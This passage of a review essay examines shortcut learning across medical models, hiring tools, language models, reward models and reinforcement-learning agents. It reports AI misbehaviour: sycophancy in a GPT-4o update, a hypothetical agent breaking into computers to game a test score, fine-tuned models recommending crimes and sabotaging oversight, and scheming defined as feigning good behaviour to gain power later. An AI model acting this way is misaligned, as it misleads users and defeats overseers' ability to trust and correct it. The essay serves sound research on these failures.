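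Their study bears more directly on simplicity bias than the others. They trained a second kind of network to turn healthy-looking X-rays into COVID-19 ones and back. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the lettering, so networks could learn real signs of the disease from these images. But the lettering was also a more reliable sign in training, because an infected patient can have clear lungs. Marty and colleagues calculated that an ideal learner would have kept using the lettering even with more images of the same kind.

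The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, announced the journal version and warned that such shortcuts could lead to wrong diagnoses if hospitals used the models. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models, because chance in training can produce different ones. All of these models were the team's own reconstructions, not products in use. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models of this kind, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

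These cases can't show how common such cues are in data where nobody planted them, because researchers tend to report the datasets in which they found something. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four collections of COVID-19 images for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases, using networks trained to detect them. It found both differences in a popular collection that computer scientists had assembled, but neither in three that medical professionals had curated. The result covers only those two cues, but it suggests that careful data collection can prevent some shortcuts.

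### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns doctors of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. This first version was a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights, not a neural network, but the case shows what can happen when hospitals rely on a model before independent researchers have tested it.

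The best-known outside test of the Epic sepsis model came from Wong and others in 2021. According to a review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026), the model had an AUC of 0.63 in that test and raised alerts for 33% of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Results at other hospitals varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) puts the range of AUCs in outside tests at 0.47 to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

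The evidence that a sepsis model relies on a shortcut comes from the timing of its accurate predictions, not from poor accuracy. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests and antibiotics, and these orders enter the health record that the model uses as input. If the model relies on these orders, it will predict well after the doctor suspects sepsis and badly before then, when a warning would be useful. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this at the University of Michigan. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* reports that accuracy fell to 62% when the model used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than guessing, with only data from before a blood culture was ordered.

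Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that her team suspected the data encoded "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". This remains a suspicion because patients are also less visibly ill before anyone orders a blood culture, so even a model that used only vital signs would probably do worse at that stage. To settle the matter, someone would have to alter or remove the orders in the records and see how the scores change, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the lettering. Wong, Currey and colleagues say only that using antibiotics as an input may have contributed to the first version's poor results.

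The definition of sepsis used as the target is a further problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues, like many others, count a patient as having sepsis only if organ failure coincides with a suspected infection, which they identify by a doctor's orders for a culture and antibiotics. A patient whom every doctor overlooks would not count as a case. The standard definition can also place the onset of sepsis so late that a model could predict it perfectly and still warn doctors too late. In a survey described in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and recommended antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the onset time given by that definition.

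Epic released a second version in 2022, built from many small decision trees and adjusted to each hospital's records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate blood test, the range fell slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90. If the new model depended mainly on these orders, the drop should have been much larger.

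Other results are less favourable. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.75 for the new version before the first lactate order. It lists medication and procedures among the model's inputs, which also record what clinicians have done. The four-system test left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases because they began within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. At a setting that caught 60% of the remaining cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. Results also depend on the scoring method. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* reports an AUC of 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per individual prediction.

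As of August 2025, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The tests measured missed cases and false alarms, which could well harm patients, but not whether patients fared worse because of the model. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence of a positive effect on patients.

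### Cost in place of need

The best evidence of harm comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study of an algorithm that US health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complicated health problems. The algorithm affected millions of people. At any given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

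The algorithm predicted what a patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had worse access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on other patients who were equally ill. Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but care for the first costs $10,000 a year and care for the second costs $6,000 because the second has trouble getting appointments. An algorithm that predicted cost perfectly would rank the second patient well below the first.

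SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, states that the algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, as its designers intended. The bias therefore came from people's choice of cost as a convenient proxy for health, not from a shortcut learned in training. More data or a less simple model would have produced better predictions of the wrong quantity. The appropriate remedy was to predict health instead, and Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Obermeyer's team was working with the developer on a solution.

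The harm is an unfair allocation of help. The 46.5% figure is an estimate of who would have qualified under a fairer rule, not a count of people who became sicker because they went without it. Even so, this is a documented case of a widely used system whose error followed the same pattern across a very large number of patients. A wrong target can therefore have the same effect that a shortcut might have under the fourth claim of the argument.

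### Amazon's recruiting tool

Less is known about Amazon's recruiting tool, although people cite it just as often. Nearly all the information comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five people familiar with the project. A team at Amazon began work in 2014 on the tool, which gave job applicants one to five stars. It was trained on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

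*Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman) describes two of the cues. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's sports team, and candidates from certain women's colleges. These are easy cues, but nobody outside the company has been able to test how much they affected the scores.

A shortage of women in the data does not by itself explain the result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 past applicants were women and that the company hired one in ten applicants of each sex. The word "women's" would not help predict who got a job, so an accurate model of hiring would give it no weight. For the word to count against a candidate, either the records must have been biased because the company hired women less often than similar men, or the tool must have had the wrong target and rewarded resemblance to a typical past CV. Public accounts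 don't show which of these happened, but neither depends on a preference for simple rules.

Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* says that Amazon made the tool treat such terms as neutral in 2015, but abandoned it by early 2017 because the company could not be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways. Arab News (2018), which carried the same Reuters report, adds that the tool's results were almost random, so bias may not have been the only reason Amazon abandoned it. The reports call the tool experimental and identify no applicant who lost a job because of it.

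### Use, cue and harm compared

None of these studies measured whether the misleading cue was simpler than the intended evidence, and in most of them the cue helped the model score well. They are therefore better evidence that shortcuts occur in real data than that simplicity bias causes them. The two models with the best evidence of a learned shortcut were research models that were never used in patient care.

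| System | In real use? | Easy cue shown to drive outputs? | Documented harm? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia risk, 1990s | No, the researchers held the networks back | Yes in the readable models, assumed in the networks | No | Wrong target |
| Pneumonia X-rays, 2018 | No | Yes, by varying the rates at each hospital | No | Learned shortcut |
| COVID-19 X-rays, 2020 | No, reconstructions of published models | Yes, by editing the images | No | Learned shortcut |
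| Epic sepsis model, first version | Yes, at hundreds of hospitals | Suspected | Missed cases and false alarms, but no measured effect on patients' health | Possible shortcut, flawed target |
| Health-care cost algorithm, 2019 | Yes, for millions of patients | No, it predicted cost as intended | Yes, Black patients received less help than equally sick white patients | Wrong target |
| Amazon's recruiting tool, 2014–2017 | On trial | Reported by unnamed sources | No | Biased records or wrong target |

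## Shortcuts in language models and agents

Large language models learn from trillions of words, far more data than the networks in the hospital studies had. Marty and colleagues' calculation implies that the extra data should help only where it contains enough exceptions to the shortcut. Experiments on language models suggest that scale has not removed shortcuts, although in most of these experiments the researchers added the misleading cue themselves.

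### Sentence patterns as a cue

The question "Where is Paris located?" has a grammatical pattern as well as a meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, call such a pattern a syntactic template, a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in the training data. If questions about geography usually follow one template and questions about food another, a model can choose the kind of answer from the template alone. In their opening example, a model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

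To test whether training produces this habit, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia in 17 categories, such as a place's country or a person's native language, and gave each category its own sentence pattern. They kept the wording vague so that no word like "located" would reveal the topic. For example, a sentence about a country said that Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of openly released language models, on 21,606 of these examples. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of data.

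The researchers tested the models on the same kinds of fact with altered sentences. Some alterations kept the sentence pattern but replaced words with synonyms, antonyms or random words of the right part of speech. Others paraphrased the sentence, which kept its meaning but changed its pattern. The researchers also borrowed patterns from other subject areas, for example by asking about a country in the pattern that training had used only for genres. The table gives the accuracy of models already trained to follow instructions, first with the usual pattern and then with a borrowed one.

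| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

With the usual pattern, the models did as well on antonyms, which change the meaning, as on synonyms, which preserve it. With a borrowed pattern, accuracy on the original wording fell by about half, and it fell as much for the largest model as for the smallest. Larger models did better on paraphrases, but only within the usual subject area. All three models failed most of the time on random words, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme example.

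The vague wording makes these results harder to interpret. "Paris has a fundamental association with" could be completed with "France" or "Europe", and often only the sentence pattern indicated which fact was wanted. The model therefore needed to learn the pattern, which by D'Amour and colleagues' distinction does not require a simplicity bias. The experiment shows that models with up to 13 billion parameters readily learn sentence patterns and apply them where they mislead, but not that a model would favor the pattern over an equally informative meaning.

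Shaib and colleagues also tested models they had not trained themselves, using FlanV2, a collection of training examples made by inserting texts into fixed templates. One task was to judge whether a text was positive, negative or neutral. When the researchers replaced words in the templates with synonyms, OLMo-2's accuracy was 85% on templates that counted as familiar and 48% on the others. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

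Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these examples, so the researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They also could not see which template had accompanied which text in training, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar if it did not. A template that led to one wrong answer will often lead to another after words are replaced with synonyms, so this sorting alone produces some of the drop.

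### Confident guesses from a surname

Shortcuts may also explain some hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and gave each a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and an employer's city. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, which the researchers could adjust, and otherwise they drew the attribute at random. They trained small language models on profiles of half of these people, with each profile written in 50 different ways.

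The researchers tested several methods for detecting when a model was making something up. Most rely on signs of uncertainty, such as a wide spread of probabilities over the next word. One uses a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Some of the methods worked well when surnames were unrelated to the answer, but most failed when $\rho$ was 0.9. At that level, a guess based on the surname is right at least nine times in ten, even for a person the model has never encountered. The model therefore generally has good reason to be confident, so a method that relies on low confidence can't pick out the wrong guesses.

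Training the models to answer "I don't know" about strangers did not solve the problem. As $\rho$ rose, they gave that answer less often. They also recalled fewer facts about people who were in the training data, possibly because the surname rule had partly replaced individual facts. Gradient starvation, in which an easy cue leaves little signal for learning anything else, could have this effect, but nobody measured it here. Larger models did no better, at least between 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

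Wang, Dong and colleagues study a much simpler kind of learner and prove that, in their simplified setting, a learner that generalises well will inevitably pick up such correlations and become overconfident about some facts it has never seen. A learner that only memorises would make invented answers trivial to detect, but it would be almost useless on anything new. If this carries over to language models, some confident errors come from the same tendency that makes the models useful.

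To get evidence from larger models, the researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. No one knows how strong the misleading correlations in real text are, so they used Wikipedia as a substitute. They counted the articles that mention both the things named in the question and those named in the model's answer, then divided by the number that mention either. If 30 articles mention both and 300 mention at least one, the overlap is 0.1.

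Where the overlap was higher, the models' self-rated confidence was higher and their answers were more consistent over ten attempts, even when the answers were wrong. In the two smaller models, the detection methods also got worse as the overlap rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group of questions with the most overlap. However, this measure does not separate spurious associations from sound ones, such as the association between a physicist and her university. The results show that strong associations go with confident mistakes, but not that the models followed a rule like the one about surnames.

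### Agents that use a tool for the wrong reason

An agent is a system that takes actions, such as searching the web or running code, to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on 500 factual questions, for which a web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code helps. They used reinforcement learning and rewarded only correct final answers. In training, every factual question included an irrelevant cue, which in one version was a label resembling a web index entry.

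The researchers then added the index label to mathematics problems. On school-level problems, the agent searched the web 40.1% of the time with the label and 0.9% of the time without it. On harder problems, the figures were 22.6% and 2.7%. Two other cues, a tag reading "reference" and an instruction about how to format the answer, raised the rate of pointless searches by 8 to 22 percentage points. An agent trained without any cues hardly searched.

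A test of final answers could easily miss this behaviour. The index label reduced accuracy on the school-level problems only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent can search, ignore what it finds and still solve the problem. The formatting instruction reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

This experiment bears more directly on simplicity bias than the one with sentence patterns. During training, the topic of a question indicated the right tool as well as the label did, so the agent did not need the label. But it did not learn every cue that was easy to spot. When the researchers put code-like labels on the mathematics problems instead, they hardly changed how often the agent ran code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the agent had learned each task. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but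 stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics.

They checked this by swapping the labels. Putting code-like labels on the factual questions, a task that the agent did learn, raised pointless searches by at most 3.5 points. A label that looks like the header of a programming notebook is no harder to recognise than one that looks like a web index, and it was just as reliable in training, so a measure of simplicity based only on the cue would not have predicted the difference. The labels probably had different effects because the model already associated web indexes with searching before this training began. How easy a cue is to learn therefore seems to depend on what the model already knows, which fits Marty and colleagues' suggestion that pretraining changes how simple a rule is for a model.

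The cue also had to be fairly reliable. When 80% or more of the training examples with the formatting instruction required a search, the instruction later caused many pointless searches. At 70% the effect disappeared, as expected if a learner drops a shortcut after enough exceptions. Deducting half a point for each tool call that another model judged unnecessary also brought cue-driven searches close to zero, without lowering accuracy.

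Yang and colleagues suggest that agents may become more prone to these shortcuts as they become more competent. If so, scale could make the problem worse. But the evidence comes from one fairly small model, one short training run for each cue, and purpose-built data. A stronger model might also be better at recognizing that a web search can't help with long division.

### What a reward model learns

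Chatbots have to answer many questions that have no single correct answer, so developers need some other way to score their responses. A common solution is a reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses for which people have marked the one they prefer. It gives each response a number $r$, and training adjusts these numbers so that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

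matches people's choices as closely as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with a high $r$.

A response's length is much easier to measure than its accuracy or usefulness. Suppose people always prefer the more accurate of two responses, which is 100 words longer in 70% of pairs and 100 words shorter in the other 30%. A reward model could score responses by length alone, adding 0.85 to $r$ for every extra 100 words. It would then give the longer response a 70% chance of being preferred, which is right on average. But if the chatbot pads a response with 300 useless words, its reward rises by 2.55, and the reward model predicts that 93% of people would prefer the padded version. This can happen even if none of the people who supplied the comparisons liked padding. The shortcut fails under the distribution shift that training creates, because the chatbot starts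 to produce responses unlike those that people compared.

A reward model can learn to use agreement with the user as an easy sign of quality in the same way, because correct responses to well-informed users often agree with them. But people may also like agreement for its own sake. In that case the reward model has learned its target correctly, but the target is wrong, as with the health-care algorithm that predicted cost. Either can cause sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators to make responses look better without improving them. A chatbot's flattery alone isn't enough to tell which of the two happened.

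The best-documented case in a deployed system is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing to ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when it collects feedback.

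According to the fuller account, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in isolation. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses. The company's automated tests mostly gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

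The case shows that an easily measured sign of approval can help push a widely used chatbot in a direction its developer did not want, and that the change can reach a great many users within days. It is weaker evidence that the model learned a shortcut. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs signal from that of the other changes. Users can also give a thumbs-up to a response they like even if it is not good for them, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups perfectly could still favour flattery. A wrong target may therefore explain the episode better than simplicity bias does.

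An agent could also pursue a score by much more elaborate means, such as breaking into another company's computers during a test of hacking ability to find out how the test is scored. This would show that the agent pursued the score in a way its developers never intended, but not that simplicity bias was the cause. A break-in is a complicated way to raise a score, and someone would still have to show that it came from a simpler rule than doing the task as intended. Strong pressure to score well could produce the same behaviour without any preference for simplicity. So could goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

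### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In emergent misalignment, a model learns much more from its training data than the data seem to contain. Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how models trained this way began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team judged 20% of the answers to eight selected questions misaligned, and 6% of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

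Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives an example in which a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

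The effect has limits. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a model that exploited loopholes in real coding tasks, the model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Data written by people, rather than generated for the experiment, caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

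The training data in these experiments fit more than one rule. Thousands of bad answers about cars fit "give bad advice about cars" and "behave badly" equally well, because no example shows what to do on any other subject. One hypothesis is that training produces the broad rule because it is simpler, as it needs no condition limiting it to cars.

Reinforcement learning provides some indirect evidence for this hypothesis. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model the full text of thousands of bad answers, while reinforcement learning gives it only a score for each answer it produces. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers and still got broad misalignment. They infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. A model trained on many stories about villains may need little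 further information to act like a villain. But this result concerns only the broad rule, and the hypothesis also requires the narrow rule to be harder to specify.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the training steps changed over time. They were looking for a narrower solution, one that fit the training data at least as well but behaved better on other subjects, and they found no meaningful example. This could mean that the broad solution is much easier to reach, or that the training schedules were too similar to lead anywhere else. The researchers accept that their runs may all have ended in the same place. They did not measure the complexity of any solution.

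Researchers have better evidence about what changes inside the models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models made them misbehave less. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four openly available models and traced them to web documents with recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

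Nadaf looked for such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless in one case and careful in the other. The differences in internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing these shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the two can be separated. The model also didn't reproduce the contrast that Betley's team found. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after training on the version for students.

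One of Nadaf's measurements counts against a particular form of the simplicity hypothesis. If the broad change were simple in the sense of the local learning coefficient, the model might have unusually flat directions along which its behaviour could shift with almost no increase in loss. Nadaf found none. The loss rose with the square of the distance, as it did in random directions, but its total curvature was about seven times as great as in those directions. However, Nadaf measured the loss around the original model, not around the broad and narrow solutions that fine-tuning might reach, so the result doesn't show which of those solutions is simpler.

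Several other explanations don't require the broad rule to be simpler. Fine-tuning might make a model forget some of its earlier training in good behaviour. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on even the most popular answers from an online chemistry forum led to some broad misalignment, although the least popular answers led to more. Forgetting safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got similar results from a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. But the model may lose something else. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that some features become less active in misaligned models and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour.

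Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, offer an explanation based on how networks store information. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent different features overlap. Training that strengthens one feature can therefore also strengthen harmful features nearby. On this account, the broad change is a side effect of the overlap rather than the result of selecting a broad rule over a narrow one.

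These explanations can overlap, since an existing persona might be what makes the broad rule easy to learn. They also lead to some of the same predictions. OpenAI found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment score back to zero. A broad rule would no longer fit the data if a few good examples contradicted it, and a persona that is easy to activate might also be easy to suppress.

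Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested four ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. The best overall was to mix in ordinary examples, chosen because aligned and misaligned models differed in how well they predicted them. These examples show the model how to behave outside the narrow task, which the narrow data do not cover. A developer can use them without knowing why the model would otherwise have learned the broad solution.

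## When the simple solution is a goal

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may act incompetently, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider the second failure potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. If training favours simple rules, it might also favour simple goals. Some researchers argue that this would make advanced models likely to scheme, meaning that they would behave well in training in order to gain power later for a goal of their own. The experiments on wrong goals used small agents in simple games, so the case for scheming is mostly theoretical.

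### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the computer generates each new level. The agent starts at the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

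The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, however much the levels varied in other ways. "Move right" therefore produced as much reward as "get the coin", and nothing in the training data favored one goal over the other.

An agent that always runs right will collect some coins by accident, so its score can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment. The agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a crude program that moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

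Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere in the level. Both results fit Marty and colleagues' calculation that a modest number of exceptions can eliminate a shortcut.

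Exceptions did not always work so quickly. In another game, a mouse had to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese was always in the top right corner. The mouse learned to go to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, the mouse continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

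### What the agent had learned

The coin agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent also had two parts, an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Although these estimates had guided the actor's training, the actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, which makes it hard to say that the agent had a single goal.

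Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. Let $\tau$ be the path it takes in the new environment. The test compares

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\text{with}\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left-hand sum is the probability of the path if the system pursues some reward $R$, averaged over many possible rewards. The right-hand sum is its probability if the system follows some fixed pattern of behaviour $d$ with no aim. Each $\eta$ is a weight chosen beforehand. If the left-hand sum is larger but the path earns little of the intended reward, the system has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of over 99.9% that a system walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. It gave about 7% for a system that repeated memorised moves and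 got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A substitute might be easier because it uses simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. Their game of keys and chests illustrates the effect of frequent feedback. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, half of which were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying. "Collect keys" is a simple goal, but the agent may have learned it because it got keys more often than rewards. The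 researchers did not measure the complexity of any goal, so these experiments are consistent with simplicity bias but do not establish it as the cause.

### Shape, colour and earlier training

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had relied more on colour than on shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite preference in a much larger experiment.

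Their agents were convolutional networks that learned to reach an object in small mazes. The object was black, red or blue and had one of four shapes, which makes 12 combinations. Brown and Young trained one agent on each combination, then trained copies of each on a further goal, for a total of 108 agents. They tested every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The test objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to pursue. Each agent made 100 attempts at each of the 276 pairs of objects.

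Nothing in training determined what an agent should do with two objects, so it might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose $A$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}.$$

For example, a 100-point lead for $A$ means that the agent chooses $A$ 64% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of these pairs, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent. This does not show that anyone could have predicted the choices from the training alone.

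Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and the colour black the weakest. Goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red cross and then on a black cross would value crosses highly but black very little. Brown and Young compare this with gradient starvation.

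They then built a model that does predict preferences from training. It describes an object by a list of features $\phi$, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks. A matrix $S$ determines how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and a constant $\tau$ determines how far training goes. If the agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal with features $\phi_g$, the value of another object is approximately

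$$V(\phi) = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi^{\top} S S^{\top} \phi_g}{\phi_g^{\top} S S^{\top} \phi_g}.$$

Suppose $SS^{\top}$ gives shape a weight of 4 and colour a weight of 1, with no interaction between them. After training on a red cross, a blue cross has 4/5 of the red cross's value and a red ring has 1/5. A single set of 57 numbers fitted all 298 agents in the full experiment, some of which had also trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted the numbers only to agents trained in one stage, the model still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the first stage did worse, but one that ignored only the order of the stages did nearly as well.

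Brown and Young call the features with the strongest influence "salient", which in their model means that the agent learns to value them quickly. Salient features are not necessarily simple. An image's average colour is a simpler statistic than the arrangement of pixels that makes a cross, so a preference for simple statistics would have favoured colour. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to convolutional networks. Black may have had little influence because the maze walls were also black, a reason unrelated to the colour's complexity.

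Marty and colleagues define simple features as those an agent learns from few examples. By that definition, salience and simplicity might largely coincide. To check, researchers could train separate agents on tasks where only the colour or only the shape identifies the goal, and compare how much training each needs. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, and all the agents had the same architecture and kind of task, so the preference for shape may not hold with other seeds, architectures or kinds of task.

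### The argument that simplicity favours schemers

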